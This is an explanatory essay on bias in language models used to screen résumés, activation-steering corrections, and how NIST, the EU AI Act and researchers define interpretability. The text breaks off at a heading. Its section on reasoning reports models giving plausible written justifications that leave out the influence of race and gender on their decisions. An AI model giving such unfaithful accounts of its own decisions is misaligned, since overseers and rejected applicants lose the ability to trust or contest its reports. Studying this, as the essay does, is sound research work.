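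Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a short explanation before the answer cut the gap to 4 points or less, but it rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The two tests that asked for an explanation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4. An employer who rewords a prompt after checking it for bias therefore can't rely on the earlier result.

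Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias remained when they deleted that language. It also appeared with details about General Motors and Palantir.

Removing the names didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced them with membership of a college's alumni technology network, some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory by more than 7 points on average. Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this gap alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

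### Reasoning that leaves out the bias

Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason, so someone reading the explanations would have found no sign of bias.

In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4, which can produce a longer chain of thought, favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned their influence.

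In one case, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Both times it noted about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree, a military background and poor presentation. It judged Williams's government experience transferable, but counted Baker's against him, along with his "outdated resume format". Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who read only that one. If Baker received his, he might waste time reformatting a résumé that the model had accepted under Williams's name.

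A model can judge a résumé without working through the decision in writing, much as Haiku could add two numbers, and then produce a plausible justification. That justification is not necessarily a deliberate attempt to conceal how the model decided. Written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model cannot solve without it.

Other researchers have found similar mismatches. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was not strongly correlated with bias in the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and give a coherent argument each time.

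However, models do sometimes mention race in their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés. They had a language model suggest details that might affect a decision, add or remove each detail, and check whether the decision changed. They called a bias unverbalized if the model's reasoning mentioned it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

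By this standard, five models had an unverbalized bias towards women and five towards Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 points. But Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A mention isn't necessarily a faithful explanation, since Grok sometimes mentioned a person's background only to call it irrelevant.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

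Karvonen and Marks correct the bias by changing how the model represents the candidate, without changing the prompt. Their method relies on a common finding that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. A layer's activations are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Moving the point in a concept's direction makes that concept stronger.

To find the direction for race, the researchers used an existing set of short, invented decision scenarios instead of the résumés. They ran the model on versions about white and Black people and averaged the activations for each group at every layer. Call these averages *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub>. The direction is the difference between them, with each number divided by how much it typically varies (σ):

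*d* = (*r*<sub>+</sub> − *r*<sub>−</sub>) / (σ + 0.0001)

The division stops numbers that always vary widely from dominating, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. Rescaling *d* to a length of one gives *u*.

The next step is to find how far along this direction each group lies on average, and take the midpoint:

*b* = ½(*r*<sub>+</sub> · *u* + *r*<sub>−</sub> · *u*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. When the model later reads a résumé, the correction shifts each activation *v* along the direction until it reaches the midpoint:

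*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, each with a typical variation of 1, and the group averages were (7, 4) and (3, 1). The difference is (4, 3), so *u* is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 8 and 3 along this direction, so the midpoint is 5.5. Now suppose a résumé with a white name produces (10, 0) and the same résumé with a Black name produces (6, −3). These also lie at 8 and 3, so the correction moves the first back by 2.5 and the second forward by 2.5, and both end up at (8, −1.5). The rest of the network then receives the same numbers for both candidates.

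The two versions match perfectly in this example because they differ only in the direction that the correction removes. In a real model they may also differ in other ways, so some bias can remain. Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender, subtract both adjustments, and repeat this at every layer and for every word-piece.

A simpler method sets the position along the direction to zero. In the example, that turns (10, 0) into (3.6, −4.8), which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The midpoint is closer to their usual input. In tests, setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

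### How well it works and what it costs

Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. With one instruction, however, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The correction also greatly reduced the gap between the two pairs of colleges in the models where that gap had been large. It did so even though the researchers had derived the directions from a different dataset, in which names and explicit labels indicated race. This result suggests that the directions represent something more general than particular names, and that race did contribute to the gap between colleges.

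The researchers checked for damage to the models' general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points, Gemma 2's by 0.5, Gemma 3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7.

The edit can also change the overall interview rate. With the legal reminder and the details about Meta, it raised Gemma 3 12B's interview rate from 43.2% to 71.6% for white candidates and from 55.9% to 73.0% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes primarily reflect the correction of bias, but removing a preference for Black candidates doesn't explain why their interview rate rose by 17 points. The edit apparently made this model more likely to select candidates regardless of race. In the simple setting, average interview rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

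An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't use this method, and the researchers could test it only on the four open models. They also did not test whether further training would work as well, and their prompts contained no detailed job descriptions.

Related methods have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that their edit worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) edit a single layer, and only when a classifier detects signs of bias in the activations, to avoid disturbing answers that are already fair. This raised the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, from 48.6% to 74.0% on questions such as whether a 28-year-old or a 58-year-old forgot a meeting, where the right answer is that there is not enough information. They did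 not test the method on hiring.

### Other models and other decisions

The direction of the bias depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on matched applications for about 6,000 real job postings. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Human employers showed a similar racial bias in a field experiment at 108 large American companies, favouring white applicants by 1.6 points.

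The models released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. Most of them also favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that changes in alignment training may explain the reversal, but they did not test this.

Bias also depends on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated suitable salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and in all ten combinations of model and role the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men. Part of the gap came from the researchers' descriptions of the candidates, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a man's name,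 title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

A model could therefore recommend more women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. Karvonen and Marks tested their correction only on interview decisions, so its effect on salary suggestions is unknown.

Some biases may have an easier solution. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) studied five models in a Japanese corporate setting and found that they favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender did not help, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the bias. An employer can do this with any model, including one it rents. The experiment with colleges shows the limits of this approach, since a résumé can contain many other clues, some of which are relevant qualifications.

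### Was interpretability the solution?

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) made a philosophical case for simpler solutions before these studies appeared. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property provides it. In Krishnan's view, people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. There may be ways to achieve that purpose without interpreting the algorithm, but anyone who defines the problem as a lack of interpretability is likely to overlook them.

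Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, Pedeferri (2021) compares describing how a network reached its answer to explaining an opinion by describing which of one's neurons fired. Even with a complete account of the computation behind his rejection, Baker might not know whether the rejection was justified.

The hiring study supports much of this argument. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing interview rates, which requires no access to a model's internals. They also tried to predict it from the models' internals, using sparse autoencoders to find features that affected the decision. Models with more features related to race or gender seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. But they had few models and many ways to analyse them, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave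 inconsistent results. They judged the correction by comparing interview rates too.

Editing the models' activations largely prevented the bias, while the obvious alternative, giving the models instructions, did not reliably prevent it with any of the four instructions tried. This is the best reply to Krishnan, because it gives even someone who cares only about preventing discrimination a good reason to look inside these models.

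This reply is sound, but it doesn't make interpretability the goal. Krishnan objects to ruling out other solutions, not to using this one, and explicitly does not ask people to abandon the concept. The correction also required little understanding of the models. Karvonen and Marks found a direction by subtracting averages and showed that changing it affected decisions. That counts as mechanistic interpretability under Barez and colleagues' definition, but Karvonen and Marks did not trace how a model gets from a name to a rejection.

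The correction also provides no user-facing explanation, so candidates rejected by the edited model learn nothing new about why, even though the law may entitle them to reasons. For an alignment researcher, the study is an encouraging example of an internal edit that controls behaviour where instructions do not. A fairness and accountability researcher might welcome the more equal interview rates but still object that rejected candidates have no better way to contest the decision.

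### Whether fairness means ignoring race and gender

Karvonen and Marks count any difference in how a model treats matched résumés as bias, whichever group it favours. Gao and colleagues defend this standard, arguing that a system that consistently prefers one group fails to treat people equally. On this view, Todd Baker was wronged because he lost an interview for a reason unrelated to the job.

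A model that treats identical résumés equally can still produce unequal results, because real applicants' résumés differ. Suppose an employer interviews all applicants who have interned at a well-known company and no others, and that 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants have done so. A model that follows this rule passes every matched-résumé test, but interviews white applicants at 1.5 times the rate of Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even without being given applicants' race or gender.

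Suppose the model also had a preference for Black applicants that raised their interview rate by 10 points. Both groups would then be interviewed at a rate of 30%, and editing out the preference would bring back the gap. Someone who thinks employers should compensate for unequal opportunities could reasonably object to the edit, though even they might not want to rely on a preference that nobody chose or disclosed, and that can grow from 2 points to 12 when an employer pastes in a page about its culture.

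Fairness can also be defined at the level of the individual. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. It is hard to know what else about the person would have been different. Changing only the name on a résumé assumes that they would have had the same education and career. The paper therefore tests two versions of each record, one that changes only the sensitive attribute and one in which a language model also changes whatever it predicts would have differed as a result. Whether a prediction counts as fair can depend on which version is more realistic.

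Anderson and colleagues warn that the direction for an attribute can carry information that is merely correlated with it, so removing information about race may also remove something relevant. For example, an applicant who ran a society for Black engineers has leadership experience, and an edit might weaken the model's representation of that too. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edited models still chose the best-qualified candidates. Equal interview rates for matched résumés do not show that they did, since a model that picked candidates at random would also produce equal rates on average.

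Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent effect that a detail has on decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether that effect is appropriate. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it. An employer with Spanish-speaking customers might consider this preference sensible, while a rejected applicant might see the language as a proxy for ethnicity.

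According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Most of the recent models in these studies tended to favour Black and female candidates, but that is little evidence about Workday's software, which would need its own test. Karvonen and Marks's edit covers only race and gender, so it was not designed to help an applicant whom a model rejects for being too old.

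## What official documents mean by interpretability

Official documents use "interpretability" and related words in several senses. These documents affect both where research money goes and what people can demand from a company or public authority. For example, editing a model's activations to even out interview rates would count as interpretability research under an agenda that people from 11 countries discussed in Singapore in 2025, but it would not give a rejected candidate any of the explanation that the EU's AI Act provides for.

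### Mechanisms and meaning at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *AI RMF 1.0* ties explainability to "the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability to the meaning of a system's output, given the system's purpose. Explainability can show how a system made a decision, while interpretability can show why it did so and what that means to the user.

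Much of machine learning uses "explainability" and "interpretability" in nearly the opposite way from NIST. Dhar and colleagues describe a usage in which explainability is the ability to tell people in accessible terms why a model produced an output, and interpretability is how directly someone, usually an expert, can understand the model's internal mechanics. Tracing a circuit inside a model therefore counts as interpretability in this usage but as explainability in NIST's.

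In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) bases the distinction between explainability and interpretability on experimental psychology. People take in a number both precisely and as a "gist", a simple version that keeps only what matters for a decision, and they prefer to decide on the gist. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation might be that the computer detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

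In a longer example, an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. The explanation consists of the weights of a logistic regression, the applicant's own values and the resulting probability, which is below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, and that they could fix this by building one. Rudin would call a short formula like this interpretable because a person can read it, but for Broniatowski, reading out the formula explains the decision without interpreting it.

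The rental interpretation suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Because it takes the system's purpose as given, it is less useful to someone who thinks the landlord shouldn't count rental history at all, as a person who has just left home or moved to the country might. Broniatowski does say that a hiring system that sorts people by race or age fails its purpose, but an applicant could not detect this from their own case, as with the refused loan.

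NIST's concept of interpretability also doesn't fit alignment researchers' concerns well. NIST assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output, but the output of a model with a hidden aim might make sense to everyone. NIST's concept of explainability is more relevant to these concerns, since NIST expects explainable systems to be easier to debug, monitor and audit.

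Even NIST's description of transparency has changed. Its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) described transparency in terms of whether a system's output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. By 2023, NIST described it as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it, which is much closer to disclosure.

### Output and decisions in the EU AI Act

Many of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 13 requires that deployers, the organisations that use these systems, be able to interpret their output. Article 14, on human oversight, also mentions interpretation.

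Both articles are closer to NIST's sense of interpretability than to reverse engineering. A caseworker might be able to interpret a score of 80 without knowing what happens inside the model, if they know that it means "check this claim" and roughly how often such scores are wrong.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act never uses the word "interpret", but it lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

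This right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI, unlike the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The person learns about the deployer's decision, not the model's computation. A deployer that bought the model from another company may not have access to its weights.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws.

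Many systems will be exempt from these requirements for longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. The exemption also covers later copies with the same design. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in 2029 that is exempt from Article 13, if the developer sold the first copy in 2027.

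Article 86's start date is less clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's amended timetable, does not list it among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. The timetable therefore doesn't settle whether someone refused a benefit today already has the right under Article 86. They could argue that they do because the system is listed in Annex III, and the authority could reply that no such system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

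### Interpretability as a field of research

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats interpretability as research into how models work internally. The main problem it identifies is that people will struggle to rely on advanced AI in defence and other high-stakes work if they cannot explain or predict what it does.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how interpretability could receive federal funding. A federal science council would name it a strategic priority, the budget office could then tell agencies to plan for it, and Congress would appropriate the money. The memo also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, which they could do by counting it against a system if its inner workings are not understood.

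FAS acknowledges that this would require a ranking that is currently hard to define, and suggests that NIST could develop the measures. But NIST's framework uses "explainability" for a system's inner workings, so a purchasing officer who looked up "interpretability" there would end up checking whether users can make sense of the output.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets priorities for technical research on the safety of general-purpose AI and excludes policy research. It places interpretability under verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Interpretability here includes the faithfulness of chains of thought, the tracing of behaviour back to training data, and the study of models' goals, as well as reverse engineering.

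In the Singapore document, interpretability also covers explainability, which means attributing a model's behaviour to features of its input. Song and colleagues suggest that this could help determine who is accountable for a failure, but they warn that current tools are often unreliable. NIST treats explainability and interpretability as separate.

| Text | Who should understand | What they should understand | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
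|---|---|---|---|---|
| US risk framework, "explainability" | Mainly people who build, run or oversee the system | Its mechanisms | Debugging, monitoring, audit | Voluntary |
| US risk framework, "interpretability" | Mainly users | What the output means | Making sense of the output and using it | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and the people overseeing the system | The output | Proper use and human oversight | Apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 |
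| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Understanding a harmful decision | In force since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not yet usable |
| AI Action Plan | Researchers and government users | How models work inside | Reliable use in high-stakes work | Government policy |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Researchers, developers and overseers | Why a model behaves as it does | Evidence that it meets its specification | Non-binding research agenda |

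### A language model that screens benefit claims

Suppose a public authority uses a language model to screen claims for housing benefit. The model reads each claim along with the payslips, bank statements and covering letter. It either passes the claim for payment or refers it to a caseworker, who decides. The model refers one claim, and the caseworker refuses it.

The next table compares four things the authority could produce. The AI Act entries follow the wording of the articles, but courts may interpret that wording differently.

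| Requirement | Circuit analysis | List of main reasons | Readable substitute model | Published documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability (US framework) | Yes, for technical staff | No | Yes | Partly |
| Interpretability (US framework) | No | Yes | Yes, if someone puts the result in plain words | Partly |
| Article 13 | Only indirectly | Helps, if the reasons are accurate | Probably | Helps |
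| Article 86 | No | Yes, if it also describes the system's role | Makes the explanation easier to write | No |
| Research agendas | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose researchers use circuit analysis to find that spelling mistakes in a covering letter activate a feature associated with fraud, and that suppressing the feature prevents many referrals. Researchers in both fields want discoveries like this. The claimant could do nothing with the circuit diagram, but the authority could stop using the model, or at least warn its caseworkers.

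**Main reasons.** The authority might write, "An AI system referred your claim for checking. A caseworker refused it because your bank deposits were higher than the income you declared." This probably gives the claimant what Article 86 requires, and she can dispute it, for instance by showing the deposits were loans from her sister. The stated reason for the refusal is reliable because the caseworker knows why he refused the claim. If the authority asked the language model why it had referred the claim, the answer might be as plausible and incomplete as those about Todd Baker's résumé.

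If the authority replaced the language model with a short points formula, its staff could read the whole calculation, but researchers would learn nothing about language models. If the language model kept making the referrals and the formula only imitated it, Rudin's objection to such imitations would apply.

Public documentation of the system's purpose, training data and error rates provides much of what NIST calls transparency, but it would not tell the claimant why the authority refused her claim. NIST adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, though it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair.

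### True notices and hidden failures

Every notice the authority sends could be true even if the model discriminates. Suppose the model screens 10,000 claims, and 2,000 of them have covering letters with many spelling mistakes, often because the claimants are writing in a second language. The model refers 30% of these claims to caseworkers, and 10% of the rest. The caseworkers find a real discrepancy in half of the claims they check, and refuse those claims.

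| Covering letter | Claims | Referred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many spelling mistakes | 2,000 | 600 | 300 (15%) |
| Few spelling mistakes | 8,000 | 800 | 400 (5%) |

All 700 refused claimants get an accurate reason. But people who spell badly are three times as likely to be refused, mainly because caseworkers check their claims three times as often. The notices wouldn't reveal this, because each one explains only why a claim was refused, and the bias is in which claims are referred for checking.

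An auditor could find the pattern by comparing referral rates, without examining the model's internals. To test for ethnic bias, the auditor would need data on ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The EU now lets deployers use such data, under tight safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but the new provision does not require them to check for bias.

Other failures would produce no notices. If the model passed every claim that contained a certain phrase, fraudsters could exploit it for months. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only to people who consider themselves harmed, and a fraudster whose claim succeeds has no reason to ask for one. Researchers who study the model's internals or testers who try many unusual inputs might find the phrase.

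Research money has the opposite limitation. If a parliament voted €10 million for interpretability and researchers spent it tracing circuits, they might discover the spelling problem and the trigger phrase. The refused claimant would still need people a research grant doesn't pay for: a caseworker who recorded his reasons, someone to put them in a letter, and someone with the power to change the decision if she was right about her sister's loans.

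### Whether to define the terms

In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues note that researchers use many terms in incompatible ways, and claim only to record how their own document uses them. Their glossary has no entry for interpretability. This let people from companies, universities and governments work on a common list of research problems without first agreeing on definitions. Using interpretability as a broad heading also leaves room for methods that nobody has thought of yet.

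A narrow definition can lock in a bad method. If a law had defined an explanation as the output of LIME or SHAP, a lender could have complied by using the trick Slack and colleagues demonstrated. Broniatowski adds that qualities like interpretability are hard to measure in a standard way because they depend so much on the user and the setting, and therefore wants standards flexible enough for different contexts.

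But Broniatowski also argues that regulators need definitions to develop measures of compliance. If the benefits authority were buying a system and required it to be "interpretable", one company could offer a model that writes reasons, another a model with tools for inspecting its activations, and a third a points formula. All three could say they met the requirement, and the authority would have no agreed way to compare them.

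Europe's experience with Article 13 suggests that postponing the details can delay the rules themselves. A high-risk system that conforms to an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The European Union cited these delays and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Deployers of Annex III systems will therefore wait 16 months longer for output they can interpret.

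A broad definition of interpretability is easier to defend in a research agenda than in a legal duty or a purchasing rule, because a funder can judge each proposal on its merits, whereas people bound by a duty or rule need to know what it requires of them. Such a duty or rule doesn't need a general definition if it specifies who must be able to understand what, and for which purpose. Article 86 comes close, since it specifies who can ask for an explanation, who must give it and what it must cover. But it does not define the "main elements" of a decision, and the refused claimant might have to go to court to find out whether they include the reason the model referred her.

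## How researchers came to use the word differently, and how far apart they are

Researchers had no standard definition of interpretability that the officials who wrote these documents could have copied. Even "mechanistic interpretability", which sounds precise, has at least four meanings, two of which describe a kind of research and two the people who do it.

### A new name for work on circuits

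In 2020, much of the most prominent machine learning research dealt with images, and interpretability usually meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Confidence in these maps was falling. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues had called them an impoverished way to look at a network, partly because a single pixel is far removed from a concept such as "dog". Also in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues drew saliency maps for trained networks, replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, and drew the maps again. Some popular methods produced similar maps both times, so those maps could not have revealed much about what the networks had learned.

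Olah, then at OpenAI, was instead studying how neurons connect to form circuits. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Gabriel Goh and colleagues. *Zoom In* argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons.

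This approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 the group turned to language models, whose inner workings other researchers had been studying since about 2016. Specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, had already found neurons that tracked sentiment and grammar, and had run their own workshop on the subject since 2018.

Many of the newcomers came from outside this field, often because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, many language researchers did not know that a second community was studying the same models.

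### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four uses of the term. The strictest of these requires a causal account of what happens inside a network between input and output. For example, a model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its attention heads look for an earlier "A" and others pick out the letter that came after it. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires the account to cover every step from input to output. The explanation in this example would not meet that definition because it leaves out how the model recognises that the text is repeating.

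The table applies the four uses to two invented studies.

| Use of "mechanistic interpretability" | A linguist finds that activations reveal which words are verbs, but does not alter them | An alignment researcher uses only prompts to test whether a model's written reasoning fits its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | No |
| Broad technical: describes anything inside a network | Yes | No |
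| Narrow cultural: comes from the community that grew out of the Circuits work | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural: any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes |

The cultural uses can put a method and its best-known application in different categories. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see what changes, as Yavuz did with the riddle about *The Lion King*. Nanda credited the technique to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing what a language model has learned. But he classed ROME, which uses activation patching, as non-mechanistic. He described mechanistic interpretability as a field that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, and did not give a strict definition.

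Some of the community's researchers have taken up gradient-based attribution, the family of methods behind many saliency maps, although Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude such methods.

Language researchers complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old results. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier to read information out of a model's activations. Earlier researchers had found that without proper comparisons, a probe can seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so anyone who didn't know this work could easily mistake a property of the probe for a discovery about the model.

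The label kept spreading despite the complaints. Students were excited about mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Many language researchers began to use the term for their own work, so it came to cover nearly all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the field has other ambiguous words, such as "feature", but that researchers usually settle what these mean by arguing at the same conferences. The meaning of "mechanistic" was harder to settle because the word also indicated which group someone belonged to.

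### Stricter definitions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define the field by its explanations rather than its members. In their view, a mechanistic explanation must describe the model itself, not a larger system built around it. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and be possible to disprove.

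Reading a chain of thought fails the first condition because it explains a whole system that generates text step by step. Showing that a neuron tends to be active during legal questions fails the third because it is only a correlation. Karvonen and Marks's correction for hiring bias would probably fail the third too, because it doesn't trace the steps from a name to a rejection.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more than matching answers. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one leads to the right sum, 95, but fails this test because the model computed the sum by other steps.

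Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that, even under a strict definition, the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to do. Someone who wants rough control over a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. By the same reasoning, a developer and a rejected loan applicant could each find the other's explanation useless without either being wrong.

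Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguished explanation from interpretation more simply in a podcast interview, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (2025). If Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator might explain that she was distracted. An interpretation, in Batson's sense, would describe how she stepped, what her knee did and which muscle fibres contracted too slowly. Batson added that an explanation needs to make sense to its audience but doesn't have to be causally correct.

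That would be a poor standard for the refused loan, though it may describe how people often use explanations. American law requires the lender to give the reasons it actually used, so the applicant is entitled to an account that is both understandable and true. Neither word covers such an account if researchers reserve "interpretability" for accurate accounts that only specialists can follow and "explainability" for accessible accounts that may be wrong.

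Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, are more optimistic about the label in their November 2026 survey. They describe scattered research communities as having increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". But the communities they mention are those that studied language and vision, not alignment and fairness researchers. They also find that researchers still use the term inconsistently and that their priorities have diverged. Some want safety tools they can use now, while others want a complete causal account of a model.

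Researchers also tell the field's history differently. Amodei credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding how neural networks work internally, but admits that his own experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences this account. Barez and colleagues go back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton was already examining what individual units in small networks had learned to represent.

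### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, which roughly correspond to research on alignment and research on fairness and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained safety or ethics keywords. A language model then removed the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers.

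Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for links involving at least one safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving at least one ethics researcher. These percentages fit a network where, out of every 1,000 links, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers, and 169 join one of each. If each person had kept the same number of links but paired up at random, about 51% of links would have joined people on the same side.

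The method makes some of this separation inevitable, though. Co-authors both acquire their paper's keywords, so neither can be a pure ethics author if the paper has a safety keyword, or a pure safety author if it has an ethics keyword. A link can therefore never join a pure safety author to a pure ethics author, however much the two communities collaborate.

Every link between the two sides must involve someone with a mixed record, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) have mixed records. A single stray keyword can put someone in this group, so the figure probably overstates how many people work seriously on both subjects. Even so, with this much overlap, the two communities are unlikely to be completely separate.

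Roytburg and Miller also state in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, which would be true even if the fields were not divided.

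Their measure of reach is more informative. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But ethics researchers are so scattered that an even smaller share of pairs within ethics, 15.0%, are that close.

The study can't show whether the two communities mean different things by "interpretability", because its keyword lists assign the word to safety in advance. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are safety keywords, while "transparency" is an ethics keyword. A paper on interpretable credit scores for refused borrowers would match a safety keyword even if it had nothing to do with advanced AI.

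### What the papers study

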